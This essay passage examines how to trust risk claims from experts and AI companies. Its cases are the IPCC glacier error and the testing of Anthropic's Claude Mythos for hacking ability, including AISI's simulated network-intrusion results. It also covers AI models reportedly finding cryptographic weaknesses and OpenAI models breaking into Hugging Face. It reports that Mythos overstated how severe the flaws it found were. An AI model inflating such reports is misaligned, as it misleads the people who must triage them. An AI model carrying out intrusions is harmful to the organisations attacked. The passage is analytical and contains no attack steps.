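A probability can also make a bad claim look well supported. In its 2007 report, the panel called the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. Glaciers that thick cannot melt so quickly. The date came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article based on one glaciologist's remarks. Reviewers questioned the passage before publication, but the authors did not properly address their comments.

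Rajendra Pachauri, the panel's chair, made the mistake more damaging in November 2009 by calling an Indian government paper that doubted such rapid melting "voodoo science". Two months later the panel admitted that the date had no sound basis.

The error appeared in one paragraph of a report of about 3,000 pages, and the summary for policymakers did not repeat it. Still, the United Nations and the panel asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. A committee chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro reported in August 2010 that the process had worked well overall. It recommended a conflict-of-interest policy, a faster way to correct errors, and more power for the editors who check that authors respond to reviewers' comments. The panel adopted many of these changes.

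Shapiro's committee also criticized authors who expressed high confidence in claims that had little evidence or were too vague to disprove. It wanted them to give numerical probabilities only when they had enough evidence. By that standard, Dario Amodei should not put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, since no agreed method would favour 25% over 5%. But a number he clearly labels as a personal guess is probably better than no number, because otherwise listeners would have to guess what he meant by "could".

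### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Speakers often hide their uncertainty because they fear it will make them sound unreliable. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and climate change. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others also read that the true figure might be higher or lower. In the last experiment, visitors to the BBC News website read different versions of a real news story.

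People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and most of that fall came from the verbal remarks. An unsure speaker therefore loses little trust by giving a range, and gives listeners more information than by saying "it might be higher or lower".

The experiments dealt with measurements with fairly narrow ranges, so people may react differently to an extinction forecast that runs from 1% to 50%. In a 2020 review of earlier experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that error ranges rarely harmed trust, but disagreement among experts often did. AI warnings are both imprecise and disputed among experts, and a company can't remove the disagreement by describing its own uncertainty well.

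### What outsiders found when they tested Mythos

A claim that a model can break into computers is much easier to check than a claim that AI could end humanity. The April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos, which Sam Altman called marketing, is therefore a good test of whether an AI company's warning is accurate.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made specific claims on Anthropic's behalf. It reported that Mythos, when asked, found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. The paper also reported some limits. For example, Mythos found a flaw in the software that separates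 customers' programs on shared cloud computers, but could not build a working attack from it.

More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and acknowledged that this made some claims "difficult to verify". They published hashes of some findings instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once the document is public, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text has not changed.

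Anthropic keeps every hash in its public ledger and marks any finding it withdraws, so it cannot quietly delete its mistakes. But a hash proves only that Anthropic had the document by the time it published the hash, not that the flaw is real. The ledger also covers only findings that the company has reported or plans to report, not those it rejected earlier.

Doubts about Anthropic's claims soon followed. In April, VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, searched public records and found 40 flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly to the Glasswing programme. Newport (2026) argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos was an ordinary improvement, since it scored 83.1% on a well-known security test, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6. He also cited experiments in which small, cheap models found the same flaws Anthropic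 had advertised.

The scores are more impressive than Newport suggests, because Mythos failed about half as often as Opus 4.6. The comparison with small models was misleading. One of Newport's readers pointed out that two of his examples came from the same experiment, in which researchers had given the models the faulty code directly, often with hints. Mythos had to find the faulty code among thousands of files. The researchers had described their result as an upper limit on what the small models could do alone.

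Better evidence came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

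AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. In May, a newer version solved the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the first simulation in 6 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

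Newport was right that AI had been getting better at hacking for years, and AISI agreed. He also thought there was no evidence yet that Mythos had changed the situation significantly, but AISI's results provided some. His advice to wait for independent checks was sound, and in this case the checks mostly supported Anthropic.

### How many of the flaws were real?

AISI had tested whether Mythos could break in, but not how often it reported flaws that did not exist. Thousands of reports are of little use without an error rate, because somebody has to read each one. Carlini and colleagues had reported in April that experts who reviewed 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. That was reassuring, but the 198 reports covered a small share of the thousands of flaws the team described, and agreement on severity does not measure how many reports were false.

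Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, had a worse experience. His blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* begins with the words "yes, as in singular one" (Stenberg, 2026). Mythos had reported five flaws in curl, but three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug, which left one vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published later that month, gives broader figures. It covers 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated as high or critical in severity and that reviewers, mostly from six outside firms, then checked. The reviewers confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and as serious as Mythos had rated them. About three in ten of the real flaws were therefore less serious than rated, so the April sample had made Mythos's ratings look more accurate than they were.

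In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that there was "something fishy" about the data because developers had fixed so few of the flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. The error rates came from firms that Anthropic had hired, the same arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's developers. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the developers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws, but its ledger showed 202. In 18 cases, developers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic told them about it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which benefits when people want better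 data on flaws, but readers could check his figures against Anthropic's ledger. He could not have made most of these criticisms if Anthropic had published nothing.

Anthropic (2026) later answered some of the complaints with figures on its dashboard. It reported that by 2 November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them real. That share includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that developers do not intend to fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, 3,225 of them without an outside check, and developers had fixed 629. The findings in its ledger had received 733 official identifiers, not all of them public yet, so VulnCheck's April count of 40 records was a poor guide to the eventual total.

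The fixes are the best evidence that the flaws exist, because developers have little reason to spend time repairing software that works. In a single version of Firefox, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws it had found with Mythos. The small share of fixes, about 12%, looks less suspicious than Schneier thought, since many of the projects depend on volunteers and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic was right that Mythos could find many real flaws, but Garrity's complaint about severity still stands, because Claude overstated how dangerous they were.

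OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, which also weakened doubts about whether such models can attack real organizations. But the break-in doesn't show how Mythos would do against a company with a good security team, a question AISI had left open.

### The International AI Safety Report

AISI can test one model at a time, while the International AI Safety Report assesses the evidence on AI risk as a whole. Governments commissioned the report at a summit in Britain in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Researchers draft the text from published evidence. Experts nominated by about 30 governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD comment on the drafts, as do reviewers from companies and campaign groups. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

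The British government provides the secretariat through AISI, but Bengio's team has the final say over the contents and does not recommend particular policies. At the climate panel, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This lets them weaken the wording, but makes it hard for them to disown the summary later. Because Bengio's team does not need such approval, it can write more freely, but governments can also ignore its work more easily.

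The 2025 edition said that experts disagreed about loss of control. Some considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but worried because the harm would be so severe. This is less satisfying than a percentage, but it describes expert opinion honestly and doesn't imply that the experts have measured the risk.

Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also runs LawZero, so he is not neutral. But he works with around a hundred other experts, and they cite their evidence. This gives readers some protection, because critics can look for what the team left out. The Royal Society's inquiry into nanotechnology also mixed specialists and outsiders.

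The writers' more basic problem is that they depend on what others publish. They cannot make a company show them an unreleased model or share internal test results. The climate panel has an easier task because no private company controls most of the world's temperature data. New AI models also appear faster than annual reports, so in October 2025 the team began publishing shorter updates between editions.

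### A danger that nobody can safely publish

Unlike some companies, Anthropic was able to publish its evidence in July 2026. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that researchers had found with Mythos. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and the other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. The attack on a weaker version of HAWK took only a few hours, so a sceptic could run the code and check whether it recovered the secret keys.

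In the next announcement, a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) revealed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not, however, name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

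The statement did make some specific claims. It said that the weaknesses were in the mathematics itself, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies promised to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, although they had previously expected to take several more years. Customers may be able to check whether the companies keep that promise.

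But outsiders could not check the discovery, because the evidence that would prove it would also help attackers use it. Even naming the algorithm would tell them where to look. Molina and Rowland did not face this problem, because knowing how CFCs destroy ozone does not help attackers. With software flaws, the problem is usually temporary, because a company can publish the details once developers have released a fix, typically after about 90 days. But a weakness in the mathematics affects every system that uses the algorithm, and replacing it everywhere takes years. Spies may also have stored encrypted messages to read later, and no update can protect those copies.

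If the companies publish nothing, the public has only their word, and a claim like "our unreleased model can break codes" is also good advertising for the model. An intermediary can help if it has enough expertise to judge the evidence, the companies trust it to keep the evidence secret, and the public trusts it to report honestly whether the danger is real.

Government agencies did some of this checking. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced on 2 December that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Britain's cybersecurity agency also confirmed the finding. These agencies have no AI model to sell and would embarrass themselves by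 endorsing a false alarm, so their statements are better evidence than the companies' own. But the British and American confirmations are independent of each other only if each country's agencies examined the evidence separately.

An intermediary has to be clear as well as honest. The three American agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but The Rupture Brief notes that on the same day the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements could be true if the danger was serious but not yet urgent, but the public had no details that would reconcile them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements.

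The intermediaries have interests too. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and so does GCHQ, the British intelligence service that includes the National Cyber Security Centre. In 2013, leaked documents led cryptographers to conclude that the NSA had deliberately weakened an official standard for generating random numbers, which the US standards agency later withdrew. People who remember this might hesitate to trust the NSA about encryption. But its warning in December is more believable because it urged people to abandon algorithms that the agency might otherwise have been able to exploit.

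Cryptographers have ways to rely less on trust. The companies' statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In 1985 Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which let one person convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In principle, the companies could use such a proof to show that they have a working attack, though they would probably have to name the algorithm it breaks. They could also have published a hash of their findings, as Anthropic does for software flaws, but the statement did not include one. Done properly, a hash would have revealed nothing about the findings and would have let the companies show later exactly what they had in December 2026.
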